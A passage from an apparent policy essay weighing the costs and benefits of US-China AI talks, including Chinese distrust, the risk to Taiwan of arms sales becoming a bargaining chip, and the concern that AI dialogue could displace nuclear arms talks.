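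Some Americans fear that Beijing will demand concessions in return for attending. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which China claims to be behind the United States and so secures better terms. The record so far is mixed. Washington tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit, so the prospect of talks did not stop it from acting. The Taiwan arms package has stayed frozen all year, but the delay began months before the presidents agreed to discuss AI.

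The United States can benefit from the talks even if China concedes nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects Chinese models to match the hacking abilities of Mythos soon, and points out that criminals could misuse a model anywhere, whichever country built it. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going". The United States benefits only if it refuses to make concessions in exchange for meetings, so it should be willing to let a session lapse if holding it would require delaying a sale or loosening a chip rule.

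Chu also said that contact helps Americans understand Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Remarks like this strengthen a Chinese objection that proposals for restraint are a trap. According to Xiao, many in China believe that American talk of AI security hides an effort to contain China's development, and that the risks of formal cooperation amid such distrust outweigh the benefits. They can cite American documents that refer to winning the AI race.

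Beijing has less to fear from duties that apply equally to both countries and set no limits. In the summer of 2026, an incident channel would have required more of Washington than of Beijing, because the known accidents involved American models. China could also propose the first draft, and leave if the Americans used the talks to collect intelligence or demand limits on Chinese companies. Xiao addresses the trust problem by narrowing the purpose of cooperation to making miscalculation less likely while the two countries keep competing.

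Taiwan has good reason to fear becoming part of a bargain. In 1982 the United States assured Taipei that it had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales. Asked about that commitment after the May summit, Trump replied, "No, we discussed arms sales," according to Mint's *Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing*, and his willingness to discuss them unsettled American allies across Asia. A senior Taiwanese diplomat said in response to the September summit that arming the island serves American interests, according to AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

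Supporters of the talks can reply that Taiwan would suffer first from an accidental war between the United States and China, so it has much to gain from a working warning channel. Taipei will find this more convincing if it also receives the weapons. The German Marshall Fund recommends that the administration begin with a small part of the arms package. Several small notifications might anger Beijing less than one large one, though they would give it more chances to protest. Washington could also brief Taiwan, Japan and South Korea after every AI session and tell them that arms sales were not on the agenda.

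Finally, AI talks could become an excuse for doing nothing about nuclear arsenals. The Shenzhen summit partly supports this complaint, since it produced only a pledge of dialogue on nuclear risks, as Kang reported. The two governments can appear to be dealing with nuclear danger by holding AI meetings and publishing a plan for "strategic stability", while China adds warheads and the United States builds missile defences.

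There is little sign, however, that the AI talks have displaced nuclear ones. The nuclear consultations stayed suspended throughout 2025, when there were no official AI talks to serve as an excuse. Cancelling the AI dialogue would not reduce nuclear arsenals. Whenever Washington announces an AI session, it could also announce whether the three-way nuclear dialogue promised in Shenzhen has a date.
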